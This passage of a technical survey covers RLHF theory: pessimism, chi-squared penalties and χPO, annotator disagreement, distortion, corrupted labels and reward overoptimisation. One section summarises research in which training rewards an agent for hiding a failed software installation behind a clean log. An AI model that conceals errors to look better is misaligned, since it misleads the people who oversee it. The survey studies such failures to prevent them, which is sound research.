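The pessimistic reward approaches the mean for large $\beta$ and the lowest reward that $p$ allows for small $\beta$. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. All three are common rules for combining an ensemble of reward models. If an ensemble is split evenly between 1.1 and −1.1 for response C, the pessimistic reward is −0.51 at $\beta=1$ and −1.03 at $\beta=0.1$. Pessimism protects the policy only where the spread of the distribution reflects the real error, and it may not, because reward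 models trained on the same comparisons can all overrate the same response.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* builds the pessimism into the reward model by fine-tuning it against responses that currently score too high. Training a policy to find those responses is unstable, so the method uses rejection sampling, which draws candidate responses and keeps some based on their scores.

Zhu and colleagues also suggested that ordinary regularisation, such as the KL penalty used for InstructGPT, acts as pessimism. Huang and colleagues disagree and propose a stronger penalty. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the data, but the earlier two-prompt example showed that it can fail at every $\beta$ even when the data cover a good policy.

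### Penalising the average density ratio

Let the data come from the reference policy, and write $C_\pi=\mathbb E_\pi[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ for the average density ratio. The chi-squared penalty is a cost on this quantity:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,C_\pi.$$

It is the right quantity to penalise because of the Cauchy-Schwarz step in the earlier proofs. Let $s^2$ be the learned reward's mean squared error on the data, after removing the undetermined constant for each prompt. The square of the mean error under $\pi$ is then at most $C_\pi s^2$, so $C_\pi$ is the factor by which squared error can grow when the policy moves away from the data.

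Repeating the four-line proof with this penalty gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)&\le s\sqrt{C_\pi}+\beta C_\pi+\big[s\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}-\beta C_{\hat\pi}\big]\\
&\le s\sqrt{C_\pi}+\beta C_\pi+\frac{s^2}{4\beta}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The bracket is the possible error on the trained policy minus that policy's penalty. It is at most $s^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy has moved, because the penalty grows faster than $\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}$. A KL penalty does not cancel the error in this way, because the KL divergence can stay small while $C_{\hat\pi}$ is huge. Setting $\beta=s/(2\sqrt{C_\pi})$ gives a regret of at most $2s\sqrt{C_\pi}$, which depends on the coverage of only the comparison policy.

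In the three-response example, $s$ is 0.035 and the policy that always gives A has $C_\pi=2$. At $\beta=0.012$, the bound is therefore 0.098, and the actual regret is 0.006. The next table compares the two penalties, using the learned reward that assigns response C a reward of 1.1.

| $\beta$ | Regret, KL penalty | Regret, chi-squared penalty | Gives C, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.219 | 0.1% |
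| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.052 | 5.2% |

The two penalties differ in strength at the same $\beta$, so the rows are not directly comparable. But the chi-squared penalty works over a much wider range of $\beta$ because it limits density ratios more tightly.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable. They take a reward model with root-mean-square error $s$ as given. For any average ratio $C$ of at least 16 that some policy attains, they prove that every method has regret of at least $\tfrac14 s\sqrt C$ on some problem, against a policy whose average ratio is at most $C$. The upper bound above is within a factor of eight of this lower bound.

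Huang, Block and colleagues also apply the chi-squared penalty without training, by rejection sampling from the reference policy. The usual alternative, best-of-$N$, draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward. In the three-response example, the regret of best-of-$N$ is about 0.01 at $N=10$ but 0.63 at $N=1{,}000$, when C is usually among the responses drawn. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, they found that as $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while accuracy under their rejection sampling method did not fall.

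#### A one-line change to DPO

To use this penalty in DPO, one has to solve for the reward in terms of the best policy. The chi-squared penalty alone does not allow that, because its best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. In the example it never gives B at $\beta=0.01$, so B's reward could be anything below a threshold. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps every probability positive. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss by

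$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)}\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right]\right),$$

where the clipping limits the difference to twice the reward range $R$. When a response becomes 1,000 times as probable as under the reference policy, its implicit reward rises by $6.9\beta$ in DPO but by about $1{,}006\beta$ in χPO. If implicit rewards may differ by at most 1 and $\beta=0.01$, two responses' density ratios can differ by a factor of $e^{100}$ in DPO, while in χPO no ratio can exceed about 100.

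The policy that χPO returns maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward, so the proof above carries over. Suppose that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class $\Pi$ contains the best policy under the combined penalty, and that implicit rewards differ by at most $V$. Theorem 3.1 then states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all comparison policies $\pi$ at once and up to a constant factor,

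$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}n}+\beta C_\pi+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

With the best $\beta$ for a given $\pi$, only the first term matters, and regret falls as $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$. In the two-prompt example where every KL weight performed badly, χPO with $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ has regret of order $1/\sqrt n$, compared with $1/\log n$ for DPO. With 10,000 comparisons and $\beta=0.01$, χPO can raise the probability of a bad response from 0.005% under the reference policy to about 0.5%.

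The best value of $\beta$ depends on $C_\pi$ for the policy to be matched, which the developer does not know. The developer can choose $\beta$ without it, but the resulting bound is proportional to $C_\pi$ instead of $\sqrt{C_\pi}$. Huang and colleagues prove that when the policies are derived from a class of reward functions, a single value of $\beta$ achieves the $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ rate for every comparison policy, but they know of no way to find that value from data.

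The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 7 for a reward range of 1 and 22,000 for a range of 5. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, remove this exponential dependence by also using ratings of how much better the preferred response is. The improvement depends on the ratings being consistent with the reward that generated the preference labels, although the method tolerates some error.

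Huang and colleagues also analyse the chi-squared penalty with a separately fitted reward model, which removes $V$ from the bound. This version needs extra prompts for policy training, but nobody has to label responses to them, so a developer can afford enough prompts to make the error from their limited number small.

#### The summarisation experiment

The earlier summarisation results for DPO come from Huang and colleagues' comparison of DPO with χPO. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against reference summaries from the dataset.

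| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the standard errors. χPO's best result is hardly better than DPO's, but χPO deteriorates much less under a weak penalty or long training.

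The experiment tests the theorem only loosely. Large density ratios made training unstable, so the implementation used a more general function, $z^\alpha+\gamma\log z$ with clipping, and a small search over $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for each setting. DPO did not have these parameters to tune. From the listed settings, only one of the six χPO results appears to use the chi-squared penalty itself. The others use a weaker power, for which Huang and colleagues expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate.

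#### Why a supervised loss is not enough

A simpler proposal adds a supervised term to DPO that raises the probability of the reference policy's responses. This term is the exploration term of XPO with its sign reversed. The derivation starts from the pessimistic problem, in which one chooses a policy and then finds the worst reward function for it. It then swaps the order, choosing the reward function first and then the best policy for it. The swap doesn't change the answer if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, but neural networks with a fixed architecture do not form a convex class.

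Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt example to show that the swap can matter. When the data contain neither rare response, both reward functions fit the labels equally well. A truly pessimistic method can choose the safe response, which is worth 1/2 under either function. After the swap, the method can only return a policy that is best for one of the two functions, and each of these policies favours a different rare response. The supervised term does not help choose between them, because both give the reference policy's responses the same average log-probability. If the tie is broken in favour of the wrong policy, the example's lower bounds on regret hold for every weight on the supervised term.

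This result rules out a general guarantee based on single-policy coverage. However, it relies on an unfavourable choice between two equally good fits, and it does not show that the added loss is useless in practice.

### A bound for correlated rewards

The results so far require the reward error on the data to be small. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the learned reward correlates with the true one on the reference policy's responses. Its theorem covers hand-written rewards as well as learned ones.

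Let $q>0$ be the correlation, and let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the reference policy. After standardising both rewards to mean zero and variance one, the learned reward equals $q$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-q^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By Cauchy-Schwarz, moving to a policy $\pi$ can raise the mean of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{C_\pi-1}$. Rearranging gives

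$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\sigma\ge\frac1q\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-q^2)(C_\pi-1)}\right).$$

True reward therefore rises whenever the standardised gain in learned reward exceeds the last term. In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.99. For the policy that always gives A, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.22, and the true gain is 0.25. The high correlation does not protect against the policy that always gives C, because its average density ratio is 1,000. The bound allows a loss of 0.75, and the true loss is almost exactly that.

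A developer can apply the bound by maximising the learned reward minus $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-q^2}\,\sqrt{C_\pi-1}$. Estimating $q$ requires some measurement of the true reward. Both rewards should be centred within each prompt before computing the correlation, since adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes $q$ without changing how policies rank. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee any improvement, because the right-hand side may be negative for every policy other than the reference policy. They also prove that improvement is hard to guarantee in general.

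Tests of the idea covered five settings, including a language model for which a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The language model's reward was 16.37 before training. Training lowered it to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. The difference between the penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation across seeds (0.27), so the evidence that chi-squared is better for language models is weak. Both penalized results use the best weight for each penalty, which a developer could not identify without the true reward.

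In the other four settings, an agent acts over many steps, and small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. Penalties on the distribution of situations the agent reaches did better than penalties on its actions in these settings. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that answers once.

### When the data cover no good policy

A guarantee against every covered policy ensures low regret only if one of those policies is good. Since $C_\pi=1$ for the reference policy, the chi-squared bound ensures that the trained policy is at most about $2s$ worse than the reference policy when $\beta=s/2$. FREEHAND ensures a policy at least as good as its reference distribution. If the data cover no better policy, neither method guarantees more than this. In the three-response example, the reference policy has a regret of 0.25.

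The guarantee weakens as good responses become rarer under the reference policy. A policy that samples only from the best fraction $p$ of the reference policy's responses has $C_\pi=1/p$, so with a well-chosen $\beta$ it outperforms the trained policy by at most $2s/\sqrt p$. With $s=0.01$, this bound is about 0.03 for a policy that samples from the best half of responses and 0.2 for one that samples from the best 1%. For a policy that always gives a single excellent answer with reference probability $10^{-30}$, the bound is $2\times10^{13}$, which is too large to guarantee anything.

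Pessimism can also do harm. Suppose the true reward of C is 2 instead of 0. C would then win its two comparisons with probability 0.6, and the dataset could be identical to the one above, with the same scores, so the 1,000 labels cannot distinguish the two cases. The pessimistic policy would still choose A over C and receive 1 less reward than the policy without pessimism.

A few dozen new comparisons involving C would show which case holds. Shared features, as in the earlier single-feature example, could also narrow the set of plausible rewards for C without new labels, if the assumption about the features is right. If the class of reward functions does not contain the true reward, the lowest score in the set may be higher than the policy's true lead, and the argument for pessimism fails at its first inequality.

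## When the labels do not follow the assumed preference model

The guarantees so far assume that one reward function produced all the labels through the Bradley-Terry model. If that is false, a dataset can cover every response and still lead to a policy with high regret, and more comparisons of the same kind do not help.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one short and one long. Of the people who might ask, 70% value the short answer at 1 and the long one at 0.9. The other 30% need the detail and value the short answer at 0 and the long one at 1. If each labeller picks their favourite, the short answer wins 70% of comparisons. But the short answer's mean value is 0.70, while the long answer's is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times1=0.93$.

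The true reward here is the mean value. A Bradley-Terry fit scores the short answer $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ higher, which predicts its win rate of 0.7 exactly. If each answer makes up half the data, no policy has a density ratio above 2. Without a KL penalty, the trained policy always gives the short answer, and its regret stays at 0.23 however much data the developer collects. The earlier bounds still hold, but they multiply coverage by a reward error that no longer shrinks to zero.

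No method can solve this with the same labels. Suppose instead that the 70% valued the short answer at 1 and the long one at 0, and the 30% valued them at 0.9 and 1. The short answer would again win 70% of comparisons, but the mean values would be 0.97 and 0.30. A policy that gives the short answer with probability $q$ has regret $0.23q$ in the original population and $0.67(1-q)$ in the alternative one, so its regret is at least 0.17 in one of them.

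### Hidden differences between annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the labelling instructions. HH-RLHF, for instance, combines comparisons labelled for helpfulness with others labelled for harmlessness.

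Their Theorem 3.1 shows what a reward model learns from such data. It assumes unlimited comparisons, uniformly drawn pairs and a reward model that can represent any function. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{y'}\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}P(y\succ y').$$

The right-hand side is proportional to the response's average win rate against all responses, known in voting theory as its Borda count. The left-hand side increases with $\hat r(y)$. The fitted reward therefore ranks responses by Borda count.

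If the responses come from a distribution $\mu$ instead, the same argument holds with both sums weighted by $\mu$. The data distribution then affects the ranking, whereas under a correct Bradley-Terry model it affects only how precisely the comparisons determine each reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by mean value when people's deviations from the mean are independent across responses, have the same distribution for each response, and meet a mild technical condition. Random errors of judgement might satisfy this, but differences between groups with different needs usually do not. In the example, the deviations have different distributions, because the short answer's value varies between 0 and 1 and the long answer's only between 0.9 and 1.

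The Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by mean value even when the majority prefers the response with the higher mean value in every pair. A further theorem extends the argument from the two populations above to show that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean value, even from unlimited anonymous comparisons.

A Borda count uses each person's ranking and ignores how strongly they feel. Whether that is bad depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot that learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students because most of its users are wealthy and prefer other content. They also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda counts can also reward labellers for misreporting their preferences.

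#### Detecting disagreement without knowing who labelled

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, does not require annotator identities. The reward model outputs a distribution of values for each response, and a wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variance in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

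A developer can then score responses by a low percentile of the distribution. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A model that scored responses by their first percentile preferred it 13% of the time, but was two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The experiment did not train a policy, so these figures describe only the reward models' rankings.

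The method can reveal disagreement but cannot recover the mean values. In the example with two answers, a normal-distribution version has only the 70% win rate to fit, and every fit that matches it gives the short answer the higher mean. Numerical ratings would solve this problem if people used the rating scale in the same way, because a least-squares fit to ratings converges to the mean value.

### How much average value can be lost

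People's choices are usually noisy, and the noise can help. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with values $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\lambda\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big).$$

The parameter $\lambda$ measures how sharply choices follow values. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.) People with a weak preference often choose against it, so win rates partly reflect how strong preferences are. In the example, the long answer wins 55% of comparisons at $\lambda=1$, and a reward model would rank it first. Above $\lambda\approx9.2$, the short answer wins most comparisons, and the regret is 0.23 again.

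Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the trained policy's average value, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\lambda)=\frac\lambda2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\lambda}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 at $\lambda=1$, 2.5 at $\lambda=5$ and 5.0 at $\lambda=10$.

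The proof constructs a population in which every win rate is exactly one half, so no method can do better than guessing which response is best. For example, at $\lambda=5$, about 42% of people could value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.35. The special response then has an average value of 0.42 and the others 0.20, so with many responses the regret is about 0.21. High distortion does not always mean high regret, however. The ratio of these averages gets closer to the full 2.5 when the group that likes the special response is tiny, but then all the averages are near zero and so is the regret.

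#### When the data come from a different model

RLHF has a distortion of at most $D(\lambda)^2$ without a KL constraint, but adding the constraint can make the distortion grow exponentially in $\lambda$. The next table adapts the proof's construction to $\lambda=10$.

| Response | Value to 99.9% of people | Value to 0.1% of people | Mean value | Win rate against $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.06% |
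| $b$ | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10% |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | – |

If $c$ makes up 99.9% of the responses in the data, almost every comparison involving $a$ or $b$ is against $c$, so $b$ gets a higher fitted reward than $a$. Direct comparisons between $a$ and $b$ would favour $a$ 73% of the time, but they are too rare to change the fit. Suppose the reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ about equally often and almost never gives $c$. A policy that has to stay close to it can only choose between $a$ and $b$, and it chooses $b$, which is worth a hundredth as much as $a$.

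All three responses appear in the data, so enough comparisons would have prevented this mistake if the Bradley-Terry model were correct. The construction requires the data distribution to differ greatly from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two are the same. Their RLHF results also apply to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their setting.

#### Nash learning

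Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible distortion, $D(\lambda)$, for every data distribution that includes all pairs. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy in the KL ball. It can therefore use the win rate of $a$ against $b$ without first reducing all win rates to one score per response.

The proof bounds the logistic curve by a straight line in each value. For $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

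$$\sigma\big(\lambda(u-v)\big)-\tfrac12\le\lambda\left(\frac u4-\ell v\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\lambda)-\frac12}{\lambda}.$$

Let $u$ be a person's value for the trained policy's response and $v$ their value for the best policy's response. The trained policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side, averaged over people and responses, is at least zero. The best policy's average value is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)=D(\lambda)$ times the trained policy's.

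This guarantee weakens as choices become more consistent. If people always pick their favourite, $\lambda$ is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound. In the example with two answers, Nash learning would then also choose the short one.

More comparisons from each person could help if the dataset records which ones came from the same person. With enough of them, a developer could estimate each person's values separately. But the lower bound still applies to any method that rarely chooses a response that loses a majority vote against every other response, including RLHF and Nash learning.

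### Modelling groups of annotators

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that use information about the user and so can give different people different answers. The algorithm needs only one comparison per person, but it must be given the groups each person belongs to, both during training and in use.

Groups may overlap. The algorithm keeps one candidate policy per group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the policies and weights of those groups. Once enough members of a group have provided comparisons, the algorithm guarantees that group a distortion close to $D(\lambda)$.

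The guarantee is stronger when a group's members want similar things. Let $R_k$ be the average value that members of group $k$ lose when they all get the group's best single policy instead of their own favourite response. Apart from statistical error, the group's average value is at most $(D(\lambda)-1)R_k$ below what its best single policy achieves. If the 70% and the 30% in the example were known groups, $R_k$ would be zero for both, and everyone would get their favourite answer. The average value would then be 1, compared with 0.93 for the best policy that treats everyone alike. If group membership gives no information about people's values, no method can guarantee better than $D(\lambda)$.

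One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person as training data. The evaluation used six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. On average, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 with the group-based method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which trains one policy for everyone. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning was worse than random choice for the worst-off group. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by judgement after seeing some of the data.

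The method did better in this test than its theory guarantees. Each training set included roughly 3,000 people. For a group containing half of them, the bound on how far another policy could beat the trained one is above 1, the largest possible margin. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses, so it is more useful for choosing from a short list than for generating free text.

### Annotators who see only part of what happened

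Labels can mislead even when all annotators want the same thing. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study annotators who see only part of what a system did. They assume that annotators form a belief about the rest and compare expected rewards under that belief, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise. If the same course of events always looks the same to the annotators, an ordinary reward model with unlimited data learns this expected reward, and training then maximises how good the results look to them.

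Suppose an agent must install software. Success is worth 1, a failure it reports is worth 0, and a failure it hides is worth −1. Annotators see the same clean log after a success or a hidden failure, and they believe a clean log means success 80% of the time, so they value it at $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-1)=0.6$. When an installation fails, hiding the error raises the learned reward from 0 to 0.6 and lowers the true reward from 0 to −1. The learned reward favors hiding the error even if all three outcomes are equally common in the data.

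Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better than a truly optimal one because annotators overestimate its results more. In the opposite problem, overjustification, a policy gives up true reward so that annotators underestimate it less, for instance by printing long logs the user does not want. They prove (Theorem 4.5) that if training on the learned reward produces a suboptimal policy, that policy shows at least one of the two problems relative to any truly optimal policy that is not also optimal under the learned reward.

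The proposed reply is to model what annotators believe and infer the reward behind their choices. But this may not determine the reward. Even if the developer knows about the 80% belief, the labels reveal only that

$$0.8\,r_{\text{success}}+0.2\,r_{\text{hidden failure}}=0.6,$$

with a reported failure fixed at 0. A reward of 0 for success and 3 for a hidden failure fits equally well, and would make hiding errors the best policy. Theorem 5.2 describes this ambiguity in general. It can disappear when the total reward is a sum over steps, because different sequences then share some of the same unknown rewards.

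Tests in four small simulated settings gave mixed support. Ordinary RLHF did not find the optimal policy in any of them, while modelling the annotators' beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that the reward would remain ambiguous, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

The method also needs to know each annotator's beliefs. Theorem 5.4 shows that, if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. These errors can still become large when the beliefs barely distinguish some reward functions. A more direct remedy is to show annotators everything in some comparisons, but this costs more. In the installation example, comparisons by annotators who can see the hidden error would distinguish success from hidden failure.

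### Flipped and corrupted labels

Random label flips are the easiest departure from the preference model to correct. If each label flips with probability $f$, a true win rate of $p$ becomes $f+(1-2f)p$. The favourite in each pair stays the same as long as $f<1/2$, but the reward gaps shrink unevenly. At $f=0.1$, a gap of 1 appears as 0.78 and a gap of 3 appears as 1.83. A developer who knows $f$ can undo this distortion.

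*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds the correction into χPO, the variant of DPO with a chi-squared penalty. It codes each label as $+1$ or $-1$, divides it by $1-2f$, and replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared loss on predicted probabilities. With single-policy coverage, regret still falls as $1/\sqrt n$, even for general policy classes.

Corruption is harder to handle when its form is unknown. In the Huber model, each label comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a response that would win 55% of comparisons without corruption may win only 49.5% in the data. This corruption can hide or reverse any reward gap up to 0.22. Two problems with gaps of 0.22 in opposite directions can both produce 50% win rates, so every method has a regret of at least 0.11 on one of them. Any guarantee for this setting must therefore include an error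 that more data does not remove.

Zhou and colleagues give the first meaningful guarantee under Huber corruption for general function classes. The squared loss helps because a single label can add at most 1 to it, whereas a label that contradicts a prediction made with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2 to the logarithmic loss.

They also find that corruption does more harm if it happens after labels have been flipped for privacy. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the correction for these flips doubles every label, including those corrupted afterwards, so 10% corruption has about the effect of 20%. If the corruption comes first, the correction only reverses the flips.

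### Preferences that no single reward explains

Some preferences are circular. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses 1, 2, 3, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 then beats response 2 in two thirds of comparisons, and 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 just as often. If all pairs are equally common, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the three responses equal rewards and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

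Regret has no meaning if there is no reward. Theorists replace it with a measure based on win rates. Let $\ell(\pi,\pi')$ be the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, minus the probability that it loses. A minimax winner is a policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from this goal:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\hat\pi)=\max_\pi\ell(\pi,\hat\pi)-\min_\pi\ell(\hat\pi,\pi)=2\max_\pi\ell(\pi,\hat\pi).$$

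In the circular example, choosing at random among the three responses has a gap of zero, while always giving response 1 has a gap of 2/3. A small gap does not imply a high average value. In the example with a short and a long answer, if everyone picks their favourite, always giving the short answer has a gap of zero but a regret of 0.23 in mean value.

#### Why single-policy coverage is no longer enough

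Huang and colleagues prove that covering a minimax winner does not guarantee a small duality gap. Their example has four responses, including $d$, and two possible preference models. The models differ only in how the other three responses compare with $d$, and every pair without $d$ is a tie.

| Response | Share of the data | Against $d$ in model 1 | Against $d$ in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1/2 | Tie | Always loses |
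| $b$ | 1/2 | Always loses | Tie |
| $c$ | 0 | Always wins | Always loses |

Always giving $a$ is a minimax winner in model 1, and always giving $b$ is one in model 2. Both policies have a density ratio of 2. But the data contain only ties between $a$ and $b$, so no method can tell from them which model is true. For any policy, the gaps in the two models sum to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. The theorem states a weaker bound of 1/8, which holds for every method at every sample size.

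Pessimism was enough earlier because regret compares the trained policy with only one covered policy, whereas the duality gap compares it with every possible opponent, including those missing from the data.

Data that cover the minimax winner paired with every possible opponent would be enough. Huang and colleagues show that a weaker condition works for an iterative version of χPO, which fits a preference model and repeatedly trains the policy against its own earlier versions. Their bound is small if the trained policy's strongest opponent is only slightly stronger than some opponent that the data cover well. The statistical error then falls as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, provided there are also enough unlabelled prompts and sampled responses. Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to corrupted and privacy-protected labels.

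## Experiments that test how data and optimisation affect policy quality

The proofs and counterexamples show what can happen to a policy under given data conditions. To learn what usually happens, researchers have to train policies and measure their true reward. That is expensive when the true reward is a human judgement, because people would have to compare responses at every stage of every run. Most experiments therefore replace people with a strong reward model, called the gold model.

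### A gold model in place of human judgement

The gold model labels pairs of responses, and researchers fit a smaller reward model, the proxy, to these labels. They then optimise a policy against the proxy and score its responses with both models throughout. The gold score serves as $r^*$, so researchers can see any gap between the two scores.

Many of these experiments use best-of-$n$ sampling instead of training a policy. Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-$n$ has a built-in limit on how much it can raise a response's probability. Each of the $n$ draws gives a response with its reference probability, so no response can become more than $n$ times as probable as under the reference policy. If the comparisons also came from the reference policy, the density ratio is at most $n$.

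However, a gold model is also learned. If the proxy shares its faults, a policy can raise the gold score by exploiting them, and the experiment will record an improvement. The labels also come from a single reward function, so these experiments exclude the hidden context and partial information discussed in the previous section. A run without failures does not prove a bound either. An experiment that draws a million responses will probably miss a kind of overrated response that has a probability of $10^{-7}$. Yet with $\beta=0.1$ and learned rewards between −1 and 1, penalised training could increase that kind's share of the policy's output to as much as 98%.

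### Curves of true reward against optimisation

The design became standard with Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

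$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at $e^2\approx7.4$ times its peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

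Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their curves bent downwards later. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mainly to the proxy's failures on responses outside its training distribution. This is the coverage explanation, but they did not test it by measuring density ratios.

Gao and colleagues found that runs with different KL penalties followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. The penalty only changed where on the curve a run ended, much like early stopping. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning reached the same improvement as best-of-$n$ at a much larger KL divergence, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation across the two methods.

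#### Collapse or plateau

Later work has confirmed that proxy and gold scores diverge, but the gold score does not always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and measured gold score as the average of two gold models. After 600 steps with a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.005$), between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off and never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, so continued training increased regret only slightly, if at all.

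Wang and colleagues credit the penalty for the plateau. In single runs, the drop from the peak was 0.067 standard deviations at $\beta=0.001$ and at most 0.007 at $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$. They also found that judges from an unrelated model family agreed with the gold models' preferences on about 86% of pairs. This makes it less likely that the plateau is a quirk of the gold models, though the judges are language models too.

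Other runs did collapse, including those in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These rewards were not fitted to human comparisons, so the pattern is not specific to reward models that are. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern for a wide range of environments and reward functions, and derives an early-stopping rule with a regret bound.

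### How much data

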